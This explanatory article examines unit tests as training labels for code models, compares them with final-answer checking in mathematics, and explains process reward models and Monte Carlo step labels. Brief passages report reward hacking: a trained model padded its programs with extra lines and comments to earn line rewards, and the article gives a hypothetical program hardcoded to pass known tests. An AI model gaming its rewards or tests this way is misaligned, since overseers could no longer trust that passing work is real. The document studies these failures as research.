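# Unit tests as a source of training labels for code, and how mathematics compares

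## How programs and mathematical answers are graded

A unit test automatically runs a piece of code on a given input and compares the result with the expected one. Programmers have long used unit tests to catch their own mistakes, and AI developers also use them to produce labels for training models. A language model can write thousands of programs, and a machine can run each one against tests and use the results as labels, without anyone reading the code.

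The quality of training labels from unit tests is disputed. In *DreamPRM-Code*, a method for training models that score unfinished programs, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2025) called these labels clean and reliable and said that mathematical reasoning has nothing comparable. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how grading works in each field and what people want the labels for.

### Running a program against tests

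Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list. That sentence is the specification, the statement of what the program is supposed to do. A model might answer with this Python program, which sorts the list in ascending order and returns the next-to-last item:

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]
```

Three unit tests give the following results.

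| Input | Expected result | Result of the program | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | 2 | 2 | pass |
| [10, 4, 7] | 7 | 7 | pass |
| [5, 5, 3] | 3 | 5 | fail |

The program is wrong because, when the largest number occurs twice, the next-to-last item is the largest number again. Two of the three tests don't expose this error, and someone who had written only those two would have labeled the program correct.

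The tests for a task make up its test suite, and a program normally counts as correct only if it passes every one. Programming contests and interview-preparation websites hide most of the suite, as Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. A contestant typically sees a few worked examples in the task description, and the site then grades the submission on hidden tests. The tests are hidden because anyone who knew that the suite consisted of [1, 2, 3] and [10, 4, 7] could submit a program that only returns 2 for the first list and 7 for the second. Contest sites also set time limits, so a program that gives the right result on every input can still fail because it is too slow.

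Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did much to make this way of grading standard for language models. Researchers had mostly scored a model's code by checking whether it matched a reference solution exactly, or by computing a similarity score such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts overlapping runs of words. But a program's text is a poor guide to what the program does. The faulty program above becomes correct when changed to `sorted(set(numbers))[-2]`, which removes duplicates before sorting. The two versions differ by only five characters, while another correct solution might share hardly a line with either. When Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for right and wrong programs on the same problems, the scores of the two groups overlapped heavily. They argued for measuring functional correctness instead, which counts a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests.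 They pointed out that human developers judge code in much the same way.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems for measuring functional correctness, with an average of 7.7 tests each. The problems were written by hand because the model had trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, where solutions to older problems are easy to find. The programs ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that kept harmful code from damaging the machine. The paper's model, Codex, a GPT model with further training on public code, solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt. GPT-3, without that training, solved none. HumanEval no longer separates the best models, which score 95% or more according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, but running code is still the usual way to grade it.

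### Comparing an answer with a stored one

Most mathematics problems in AI training come with a stored final answer. Grading software finds the final answer in the model's solution, rewrites it in a standard form and checks whether it equals the stored one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automatic grading, calls such programs answer checkers and distinguishes them from checkers that execute the response, such as test suites.

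If every answer is a whole number, comparing characters is enough. Otherwise the software has to recognize equivalent expressions, because 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 are all the same answer. One of the graders that *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audits first checks for an exact character match, then checks for two numbers that agree to within one part in ten thousand, and finally uses a computer algebra program to test whether the two expressions are equal. *CWM* (2025), the report on a language model for code research, describes a more lenient arrangement, in which two separate checkers examine the answer and either one can approve it. One checker builds a set of equivalent expressions for each answer and tests whether the sets share an expression.

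None of this software checks the reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid step, and an answer checker would give full marks. Whether that is a grading error depends on what the grade is for. *Checking the Checkers* notes that if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive, meaning a wrong solution that passes the check. The faulty sorting program similarly passes a two-test suite because the tests check only results. But a test suite can run the same program on any number of inputs, while an answer checker has only one answer to check.

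### Scoring whole solutions and scoring steps

Grading requires a test suite for a program or a known answer for a mathematics problem, and users seldom have either. People who ask a model for a new program usually have no test suite for it, and they would have less reason to ask about a mathematics problem if they already knew the answer.

Chen and colleagues gave a version of Codex extra training on correct standalone functions and had it attempt each HumanEval problem 100 times. For 77.5% of the problems, at least one attempt passed the tests. Without the tests, choosing the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability solved only 44.5%, compared with 37.7% for a single attempt. A better way of choosing could therefore solve many more problems without any improvement in the model that writes the code.

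Best-of-N selection is the practice of sampling N solutions and keeping the one that a scoring rule ranks highest. The scoring rule is often a reward model, a separate model trained to predict how good a solution is. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores completed solutions and is trained on labels for them, such as the results of test suites or answer checks. A process reward model (PRM) scores each intermediate step, so its training requires step labels, or assessments of unfinished work, which are much harder to obtain.

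Since a PRM produces many scores for one solution, best-of-N selection needs a rule for combining them. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FunPRM*, the successor to *DreamPRM-Code*, give the usual one, which is to take the average:

$$f(\tau) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(s_t)$$

Here $\tau$ is the whole solution, $T$ is the number of steps in it, $s_t$ is the solution up to and including step $t$, and $f(s_t)$ is the PRM's score for that prefix. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.7 overall. The system computes this overall score for each of the N solutions and returns the solution with the highest.

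Works define step scores differently, which causes some confusion. *FunPRM* defines a step's score as the likelihood that the solution, continued from that point, will end up correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, describes labels that record whether the step itself is correct, which need not show whether the solution is progressing toward a correct answer. For example, a solution may open with several true statements that don't help solve the problem.

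The simplest use of a PRM is to choose among finished samples. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also describes systems that use the scores while a solution is still being written. Such a system might sample several candidates for the next step and continue from the one with the highest score, so that it abandons weak lines of reasoning early. The scores can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and an algorithm adjusts it to make attempts like the highly rewarded ones more likely.

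Where an automatic check exists, reinforcement learning does not need a reward model, because the result of the check can serve as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off between rewarding the outcome and rewarding individual steps. An outcome reward is easy to collect, but it gives a single score to a solution that may be very long and does not show which step went wrong. Step rewards carry more information but are harder to collect, and if they are poorly designed, a model can more easily learn to earn them without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

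### From final answers to step labels

The first reward models of this sort for mathematics learned only from final answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They briefly trained one language model on the problems, had it write 100 solutions to each, and labeled every solution by whether it reached the correct final answer. They then trained a second model, which they called a verifier, to predict the labels. On new problems, the system again wrote 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest predicted chance of being correct. With the verifier, a model of 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one of 175 billion that had only the ordinary training, a gain that Cobbe and colleagues equate with making the model about 30 times larger.

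Their work already contains two warnings about such scores. They acknowledged that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning and so get the wrong label. They also found that writing more solutions per problem improved the results up to about 400, then made them worse. They attribute the decline to a wider search eventually finding wrong solutions that happen to score well.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used GSM8K to test whether labels on individual steps work better than labels on final answers. They had no reliable way to grade steps by program, so they hired people to read 1,560 of the model's solutions and mark the first major mistake in each, which gave them 9,856 step labels. They then chose among 96 solutions per problem using either a reward model trained on final-answer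 labels (ORM) or one trained on step labels (PRM). The error rates were nearly the same, with wrong final answers on 14.8% of problems using the ORM and 14.1% using the PRM.

The reasoning behind the right answers differed more. One model was trained by reinforcement learning on final answers, without any human-written solutions, and annotators found a mistake in 12.4% of its solutions that had reached the right answer. For a model trained with the PRM, the figure was 3.8%, but that model had also begun by imitating human-written solutions. Another model that began the same way, then trained on final answers and had an ORM choose among its solutions, did about as well, at 3.7%. Uesato and colleagues count imitating human-written steps as a form of process supervision, so the results support their claim that process supervision mattered, but are weaker evidence that the labels on individual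 steps did. The estimates are also rough. The 12.4% figure becomes 2.1% if both annotators had to find a mistake, and 22.8% if one was enough.

The following year, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made PRMs popular. It used MATH, a much harder set of problems, and far more human labels. People marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. To make good use of the labelers' time, the researchers mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current PRM had rated highly. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. A model derived from GPT-4 then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The solution that the PRM ranked highest was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

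Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, whereas *FunPRM* averages them. The product represents the probability that every step is correct, so one low score reduces it sharply. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.24. Multiplying also slightly disadvantages long solutions. The choice of rule made little difference here, since using only the lowest step score gave 77.6%.

The gap of almost six points between the PRM and the ORM does not isolate the effect of step labels, because the two models learned from different solutions and the ORM had about ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM replaced the human labelers, so that several small reward models could learn from identical solutions with different kinds of label. The models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues suggest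 that Uesato and colleagues saw so little difference because they had so few step labels. In the same experiment, an ORM improved noticeably when its labels came from the large PRM's assessment of the whole solution instead of from matching the final answer. Some of the ORM's weakness in mathematics therefore came from bad final labels, and that weakness should be smaller where final labels are better.

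Like HumanEval, these problems are no longer useful for measuring the best models. The 500 test problems became a separate benchmark, MATH-500. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 among the models whose developers no longer report a MATH-500 score. Only the comparison between kinds of label remains of interest.

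Human step labels on the scale of PRM800K are expensive, and most later work replaces them with Monte Carlo labels, which estimate the value of a partial solution from how often sampled completions of it are correct. Researchers disagree about whether step scores of any kind are worth using when a model can train on the final verdict alone. They also disagree about how often test suites pass wrong programs or reject correct ones, and how much these errors harm a model trained on the verdicts. The claim that mathematics has no labels as good as those for code is also open to question, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

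## Why tests can judge a finished program but not an unfinished one

People who call test results clean labels have good reasons. Running a program against tests takes no human labor and usually little computing time. A program that behaves the same way on every run gets the same verdict each time, whereas Uesato and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about whether a solution contained a mistake. The verdict also depends only on what the program does, not on how it is written.

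Zhang and colleagues rely on these advantages in *DreamPRM-Code*, where a private test system grades each completed program. They treat the resulting labels as ground truth and use them to correct much noisier scores for unfinished programs, but they don't measure how often the labels are wrong. In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) give a reason to trust such labels. They point out that coding problems usually come with several unit tests, so wrong code is unlikely to pass all of them.

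Extra tests are easy to produce once someone has a correct program for the task. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a short program that generates inputs, including edge cases (unusual or extreme inputs, such as the longest list the task allows). Trusted human-written code then computes the expected results, so the model doesn't have to work them out. One input-generating program can supply many tests.

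### How many tests it takes to rule out luck

Suppose that a wrong program gives the wrong result on a fraction $e$ of all inputs, and that each of $n$ tests uses an independent random input. The program passes any one test with probability $1-e$, so its chance of passing them all is

$$P(\text{pass all } n \text{ tests}) = (1-e)^n$$

| Share of inputs with a wrong result | 3 tests | 10 tests | 30 tests | 100 tests |
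|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.00003 |
| 1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 0.1% | 0.997 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

A program that is wrong on 10% of inputs will probably pass three tests but will almost certainly fail at least one of 100. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs still passes all 100 more than a third of the time. Large test suites are therefore very reliable at catching programs that fail often, but much less reliable at catching programs that fail only in rare cases.

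The same formula bounds the error rate $e$ of a program that passes all $n$ tests. Setting $(1-e)^n$ equal to 0.05 and solving for $e$ gives roughly $3/n$ for more than about 30 tests, so 100 passes bound the error rate at about 3% with 95% confidence. For eight tests, close to the HumanEval average, the exact bound is 31%. "95% confidence" means that a program with a higher error rate would have failed at least one test at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that a particular passing program is within the bound, which also depends on how many bad programs the model writes.

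Real tests are not independent random draws, so a suite can be stronger or weaker than the formula implies. It is stronger when someone has chosen the inputs well. The faulty `second_largest` program from the previous section fails only when the largest number occurs twice. A thousand short lists of random numbers up to a billion would almost certainly miss the error, but the single list [5, 5, 3] exposes it. Careful test writers look for such cases. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, built suites with 10 ordinary tests and an average of 20.6 edge cases per problem.

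A suite is weaker than the formula implies when its tests resemble one another. The lists [1, 2, 3] and [10, 4, 7] are different inputs, but they are equivalent for finding this error. Inputs that make a program fail often cluster in contiguous regions, according to *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019), so even a large suite can find nothing if none of its inputs fall in those regions.

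Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how much this can matter. They study safety software, such as the protection system of a nuclear power plant, which has to respond correctly to a sequence of demands. Their model adds a parameter $\lambda$, the probability that one failure is followed by another:

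$$P(\text{pass all } n \text{ tests}) = (1-e)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)e}{1-e}\right)^{n-1}$$

If $\lambda$ equals $e$, a failure makes the next one no more likely, and the expression reduces to $(1-e)^n$. If $\lambda$ is 1, it reduces to $1-e$, and 100 tests are no more likely to expose a wrong program than one test is. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, a program that is wrong on a tenth of inputs passes 100 tests with a probability of about 0.30, compared with 0.00003 under independence. The same arithmetic applies to a test suite full of similar inputs, even though a suite is not a sequence of demands on a running system.

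Programs written by language models give some idea of how often a few easy tests miss an error. Nogueira and colleagues collected solutions to 224 contest-style problems from twelve models, most of them small or fairly old by now, and first ran three basic tests on each solution. About 59% of the solutions passed, but almost a third of those failed at least one test in the full suite.

They also found that different solutions to a problem tend to fail on the same inputs. On ordinary tests, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected if they failed independently, compared with 71.8% on edge cases. A test suite that lacks the kind of input that exposes a common mistake will therefore pass many wrong programs, possibly from several models. The resulting label errors would follow a pattern that a model can learn, and collecting more solutions would not average them out.

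### Why a prefix has no verdict

A test needs a result to check, and most unfinished programs don't produce one. If a model has written `return sorted(numbers` and not yet the closing parenthesis, Python reports a syntax error before it runs anything. Waiting for the end of a line helps only a little. Suppose the model has written this much of the running example:

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
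    ordered = sorted(numbers)
```

This code runs, but the function returns nothing, so it fails every test. The failures are uninformative because every solution that starts this way fails at this point, including those that will turn out to be correct. The next line could be `return ordered[-2]`, which produces the faulty program again, or `return sorted(set(ordered))[-2]`, which produces a correct one. The tests can distinguish the two only after the model has written that line.

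Dai and colleagues describe the resulting reward as sparse because it arrives only when the program is complete. A model whose attempts all fail has nothing to learn from. They note that human programmers seldom start again when a test fails, and instead find the faulty part and fix it.

Getting incomplete code to run is itself a research problem. *AgentExecutor* (2026) uses several AI agents to supply the context that a code fragment needs, and measures success by how much of the fragment executes. Running a fragment is useful for studying what it does, but code can execute in full and still be wrong.

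*Execution Guided Line-by-Line Code Generation* (2025) comes closer to testing a prefix. Its system samples several continuations of a partial solution and cuts each back to the part that is valid Python. It then runs these versions on the available tests and gives the model a record of what happened. But each test runs the prefix together with a sampled continuation, so a failure may come from an error in the continuation.

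### Three meanings of "correct step"

Labeling steps requires a definition of correctness that does not depend on testing the unfinished program directly. Researchers use at least three such definitions, and the same step can be correct under one and incorrect under another.

The most familiar definition of a correct step is that it is valid in itself. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reserves the term "process reward model" (PRM) for models that evaluate this, and uses "value model" for one that predicts whether the solution will end up correct. Validity is fairly clear in mathematics, because most lines of a solution make a claim that is true or false. But a line of code is an instruction. An instruction to sort a list, for example, is neither true nor false, and it can be a mistake only in relation to what the rest of the program needs.

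Another definition asks whether a correct completion still exists. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, state this formally. If $L$ is the set of acceptable complete programs, the set of acceptable prefixes is

$$L^p = \{\, s \mid \exists s' : s \circ s' \in L \,\}$$

where $s \circ s'$ means the text $s$ followed by the text $s'$. A prefix is acceptable if at least one continuation, possibly an empty one, turns it into an acceptable program. Mündler and colleagues apply this to programs that compile. Dai and colleagues apply the same idea to tests, and count a prefix as correct if it can be extended "by any means" into a program that passes them all.

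The prefix that sorts the list meets this standard, since a correct ending exists. The following one is different:

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    numbers.remove(max(numbers))
```

The second line deletes one copy of the largest number. It turns both [5, 5, 3] and [10, 5, 3] into [5, 3], but the correct results for those lists are 3 and 5, respectively, so no further lines in the function can get both right. The code is still legal Python, and if the next line were `return max(numbers)`, the finished program would pass two of the three tests in the original table.

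Taken literally, "by any means" is too loose a standard to be much use in Python. A later definition of a function replaces an earlier one with the same name, so a model could leave the faulty lines in place and rewrite the whole function correctly below them. Even the second prefix would then count as completable.

Researchers can't search through every possible completion, so they sample some from a model. This leads to a third definition, in which a step is good to the extent that this model is likely to finish correctly from there. *SCAN* (2025), a method for reducing errors in sampled labels, distinguishes this sharply from the correctness of the step, because the model that writes the completions makes mistakes. If a weak model follows `ordered = sorted(numbers)` with the faulty `return ordered[-2]` seven times out of ten and a correct ending otherwise, the prefix scores 0.3, although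 there is nothing wrong with it. With a stronger model, the same prefix might score near 1. A stronger model might also work around an earlier error, which would give a faulty step a high score.

Dai and colleagues wanted to measure whether a prefix has any correct completion, but their labels also depend on the model, because they accept a prefix only if one of the model's sampled completions passes the tests. An "incorrect" label may mean that no correct completion exists, or only that the model failed to find one.

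### Checks that work before the program is finished

Some tools can check a program before it is complete, but most can detect only errors that are already present. A partial program that passes these checks may still not lead to a correct one.

Compilers, which translate code into a form that a machine can run, are the most common example. Many programming languages assign each value a type, such as number or text, and the compiler rejects code that mixes types in forbidden ways. Mündler and colleagues examined programs written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, and found that 94% of compilation errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors.

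An ordinary type checker expects a complete program, so it rejects even prefixes that contain no errors. Mündler and colleagues therefore built a checker that determines whether a prefix can still become a well-typed program. In one of their examples, CodeLlama 34B has written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` expects text, but `num` is a number. The checker rejects the continuation `, 10)`, which would pass the number unchanged, and accepts `.toString()`, which first converts it to text. The model chose the faulty continuation without the checker and the valid one when the checker ruled that out.

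They reported that the method more than halved compilation errors and increased the number of programs that passed their tests by 3.5% to 5.5%. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tried the same method on the same six models but found that significantly more programs passed their tests without the checker in nearly every configuration. For example, with Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, at the setting with the least randomness, the pass rate was 82.3% without the checker and 72.3% with it.

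Biagiola and colleagues blame gaps in the checker. It covers only part of TypeScript and doesn't allow, for instance, a reference to a function that appears later in the file. It therefore rejects some prefixes that have good completions, and the model has to continue with code it would rarely write, sometimes until it runs out of time. Their experiments with a syntax checker support this explanation. Versions with gaps reduced functional correctness, while a version without gaps improved it by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter model.

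Wrongly rejecting a prefix is worse than wrongly accepting one. *Generative Compilation* (2026), a system that gives a model compiler feedback while it writes, follows this principle. If the system accepts a prefix that no continuation can fix, a later check or the final compilation can still catch the error, but a false alarm makes the model abandon code that could have become a correct program.

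Even a perfect type checker would miss many of the errors that make programs fail their tests. When Gemma 2 2B wrote HumanEval programs with the type checker on and a moderate level of randomness, 93.2% compiled but only 31.8% passed their tests. The faulty `second_largest` program also contains no type error.

A finished function can also run before the rest of the program exists. Zhang and colleagues treat each function as one step in *FunPRM*, as they did in *DreamPRM-Code*, but these steps can't always be tested as they are written, because the prompt asks for the main function first and the helper functions afterward. In the example from *DreamPRM-Code*, the main function calls `dijkstra`, which finds shortest paths, and `build_graph` before the model has written either, so running it at that point would cause an error.

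If the model wrote each helper function before the code that calls it, the helper could run as soon as it was complete. However, the tests that come with a task check the program as a whole. Someone would still have to work out what each helper the model invents is supposed to do, and write tests for it.

Verification is a stronger check than testing. In the programming language Dafny, the programmer writes a mathematical specification alongside the code, and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets it. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) explains that the proof establishes correctness in general, while testing covers a finite number of runs.

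*VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024) uses such verifiers on unfinished programs. It writes a program piece by piece in Dafny or Coq, another language with machine-checked proofs, and explores alternative continuations as branches of a tree. The verifier scores each partial program +1, 0 or −1. In one example, the opening words of a data type definition get 0 because there is not yet enough to check. The score rises to +1 when the model has written the first case of the definition, then falls to −1 when the model later adds a function with a clause that doesn't belong there.

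Once a partial program has failed, no continuation can fix it, so the system drops that branch. A score of +1 is much weaker evidence, because a partial program can be verified so far and still have no correct completion. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore treat the score as an upper bound on the partial program's value. The verdicts also come late, because Dafny checks a function at a time. In the example, the verifier detected the misplaced clause only when the whole function was complete.

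The checks still helped. On 15 problems, with a budget of 5,000 tokens (the units of text a model produces), the system's average success rate was about 30 percentage points higher than with repeated sampling of whole programs. Because the model wrote its own theorem statements, it could have proved something easier than the task required, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues added a hidden check that the proven statement was the right one.

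Another approach, program refinement, allows every intermediate step to be checked. It starts with a formal specification that no computer can run and turns it into code through a series of steps, each of which must preserve the specified behavior. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (2024) proposes combining this approach with language models. The model chooses which rule to apply and writes the corresponding code. If its attempts repeatedly fail, the system goes back a step and the model chooses another rule. Unlike tests, this method can establish that an individual step is valid, but someone first has to express the task formally. Most coding tasks come with only a description in ordinary language and some tests.

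### Two versions of the contrast with mathematics

Zhang and colleagues have described the difference between code and mathematics in two ways. In *DreamPRM-Code*, from December 2025, they wrote that in mathematics "intermediate and final reasoning states typically lack automatic evaluation". In *FunPRM*, which followed within weeks, they made the narrower claim that graders usually accept a mathematical solution if it contains the right answer, which faulty reasoning occasionally produces.

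The earlier version is wrong about final states. Software has graded final answers automatically since the first reward models for mathematics, and the usual way of estimating step labels in mathematics relies on this grading to decide which sampled completions are correct. The earlier version also ignores formal proofs. Its claim about intermediate states is mostly true of ordinary written mathematics, but it is also true of ordinary code. *DreamPRM-Code* had to correct noisy labels for unfinished programs because reliable ones were not available.

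A bad method that happens to work on one input will often fail on another, so a test suite can catch errors that an answer checker, which looks at only one input, would miss. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. If the pupil had to submit the method as a program, a test suite could also run it on 12/24, where striking out the twos gives 1/4 instead of 1/2.

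Dai and colleagues had made much the same comparison in 2024 but drew a different conclusion. They consider it essential to check intermediate steps in mathematics, because faulty reasoning can still produce right answers. They see less need to do so in code, since the tests already catch most wrong programs, and they use step scores mainly to help the model explore during training. Zhang and colleagues see good final labels as a way to improve step scores, which they then use to choose among finished programs.

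A single comparison can be strong evidence when many answers are possible. A random guess at a whole number from 0 to 999 is right once in a thousand times, while a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Partly sound reasoning that reaches the right answer despite a mistake is a bigger problem, because it happens much more often than a lucky guess among a thousand numbers. The advantage of code depends on having enough tests that differ enough from one another. A test suite with only one input would accept the pupil's method, just as the answer checker does.

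## How test results are turned into scores for intermediate steps

Tests can only check finished programs, so researchers label a partial program by having a model finish it several times and running the tests on each result. The method comes from mathematics, where completions are checked against a stored final answer instead. *Math-Shepherd* (2024) used it to replace human step labels, and OmegaPRM, from the same year, reduced the computation needed by searching for the first bad step instead of labeling every step separately.

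### Sampling completions

Let $s_t$ be the program up to and including step $t$, and let $c_1, \ldots, c_K$ be $K$ completions that a model writes for it. The soft label is the share of the completed programs that pass every test:

$$\hat{y}_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[\,s_t \circ c_k \text{ passes all tests}\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The hard label records only whether at least one completed program passes:

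$$\hat{y}_t^{\text{hard}} = \max_{k}\; \mathbb{1}[\,s_t \circ c_k \text{ passes all tests}\,]$$

One prefix of `second_largest` sorts the list with `ordered = sorted(numbers)`. If $K$ is 8, and four completions remove the duplicates and return the right number while the other four end with the faulty `return ordered[-2]`, the soft label is 4/8, or 0.5, and the hard label is 1. Another prefix deletes one copy of the largest number, an error that no ordinary ending can correct. If all eight completions of this prefix end with `return max(numbers)`, each fails the test on [5, 5, 3], so both labels are 0.

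Some methods instead average the share of tests that each completed program passes. The faulty programs here all pass two of the three tests, which changes the picture:

| Prefix | Soft label | Hard label | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the list | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Deletes one copy of the largest number | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

Partial credit is useful on hard problems, where every completion may fail at least one test and the other two labels would then be 0. But it also gives a prefix that can't lead to a correct program almost as high a score as one that can. None of the three labels reflects errors that the test suite misses. Without the test on [5, 5, 3], both prefixes would score 1 in every column.

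Eight completions are a small sample. If the true chance of success is $p$, the soft label has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

which is about 0.18 when $p$ is 0.5 and $K$ is 8. In that case the label comes out at 0.25 or lower, or at 0.75 or higher, 29% of the time. Halving the error takes four times as many completions, and getting it down to 0.05 would take 100 for every prefix.

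Hard labels have a different weakness. A prefix with a 10% chance of success gets a hard label of 0 if all its completions fail, which happens 43% of the time with eight completions and 12% of the time with 20. Sampling more completions reduces these misses, but it also raises the chance that a wrong program passes the tests, and a single false pass makes the label 1.

### Errors that more sampling does not remove

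As $K$ grows, the soft label converges to the probability that one particular model finishes the program correctly. That probability depends on the model as well as the prefix, so two models can give precise but very different labels to the same line. A larger sample does not reduce this bias.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used seven models to produce hard Monte Carlo labels for mathematics and compared them with the human labels in PRM800K. The two kinds of label agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on the model. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1% agreement, slightly less than the 65.5% of a mathematics model with 1.5 billion. Part of the disagreement arises because the human labelers judged whether a step was valid, while the completions measure whether the model can still reach a correct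 answer.

Much of the remaining error comes from completions that correct an earlier mistake. Xie and colleagues had a second language model read each successful completion and decide whether it had corrected the step being scored. If so, they counted the completion as a failure for that step. With the best pairing of models, agreement with the human labels rose from 61% to 71%.

Filtering still leaves good steps with low labels because a weak model failed to complete the solution from them. A failed completion contains no evidence that the step before it was sound, so Xie and colleagues dealt with these labels during training. They trained a PRM on the filtered labels and used it to score every step again. Where the new score differed from the label by more than a set threshold, they replaced the label with the score. They then retrained the PRM and repeated the process. This works only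 if the PRM's scores are right more often than the labels they replace, which is why they filtered first.

ProcessBench is a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions. Its F1 score combines accuracy on solutions that contain an error with accuracy on those that don't. The average F1 score rose from 30.4 for the model trained on raw labels to 44.3 after filtering and 57.4 after the repeated retraining. The model trained on raw labels was mostly too lenient. On grade-school problems, it recognized 92.7% of the correct solutions but located the error in only 33.2% of the faulty ones.

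The gains were smaller when the PRMs were used to choose among eight solutions. The PRM trained on raw labels picked a correct solution 71.5% of the time, worse than the 72.7% the model got by answering once without random sampling. The full method reached 75.9%, while taking the most common of the eight answers gave 75.8%.

These experiments cover only mathematics, but completions of a program can also work around an earlier mistake, for example by redefining a faulty function.

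### Lines as steps

Written mathematics divides fairly naturally into steps. Code can be divided into lines or functions, but some researchers score the plain-language plan written before the code, or treat each complete draft as a step. The choice of step determines what the tests can be used for.

To label the lines of a program that the model has written, Dai and colleagues cut it off at the middle line and sample up to 20 completions. If any of them passes all the tests, the first unrecoverable error must come later, so they repeat the procedure in the second half. Otherwise they repeat it in the first half. If the first three lines of a five-line program can be completed so that it passes all the tests, but the first four cannot, they label lines 1 to 3 as +1 and lines 4 and 5 as −1. For a program of 30 lines, this binary search needs at most 100 completions, compared with 600 for labeling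 every line separately.

The shortcut assumes that once one line is labeled a dead end, every later line will be too. This is true of ideal labels, because if no ending to the first ten lines gives a program that passes the tests, no ending to the first eleven can either. It may not be true of sampled labels, because a model may fail 20 times from an early line and succeed from a later one, where more of the work is already done.

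Dai and colleagues used the resulting PRM in two ways during reinforcement learning. First, they used it to reward each line directly. They added the average line score to the test reward of 0 or 1, with a weight of 0.25 for programs that failed and 0.025 for programs that passed. A failing program could therefore earn at most 0.25 and a passing one at least 0.975, so high line scores could never make up for a failed test. Second, they used the PRM as the starting point for the value model, the part of the training algorithm that predicts how much reward to expect from each point onward. They did this because the PRM had already learned something very similar.

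The model soon learned to exploit the line rewards. Summing the rewards let it get a higher total by writing more lines, so Dai and colleagues switched to the average. The model could still pad its programs with comments, which are easier to write than correct code, so they gave comments a neutral label of 0.

On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of 612 contest problems in the version they used, the two models they trained solved the following shares at the first attempt:

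| Use of the PRM | Qwen2.5-7B | Doubao-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 28.2% |
| Starting point for the value model | 29.6% | 28.2% |
| Line rewards | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Both | 30.1% | 29.8% |

The improvement is about 16 problems for Qwen2.5-7B and 10 for Doubao-Lite. For Qwen2.5-7B, most of that improvement appeared without any line rewards. The PRM helped mainly with longer programs. For answers under about 100 tokens, its effect was neutral or slightly negative.

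The choice of training data mattered as much as the method. When the PRM learned from all the labels, Doubao-Lite solved 26.9% of the problems, fewer than with no PRM. It reached 29.8% only when the PRM's training data was limited to failed programs containing a prefix the model could still complete. In these programs, the labels change from +1 to −1 partway through. A program whose lines all have the same label doesn't show where the code went wrong.

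*Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PRLCoder, a system that labels individual lines of code without sampling completions. It starts from a correct program and has a stronger model rewrite one line at a time, aiming either to change what the line does or to preserve it. The system then runs the altered line with the rest of the original program and labels the line positive or negative based on the test results.

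These labels don't depend on how well a model finishes programs, but they do depend on the particular program around the line. Suppose the original is

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(set(numbers))
    return ordered[-2]
```

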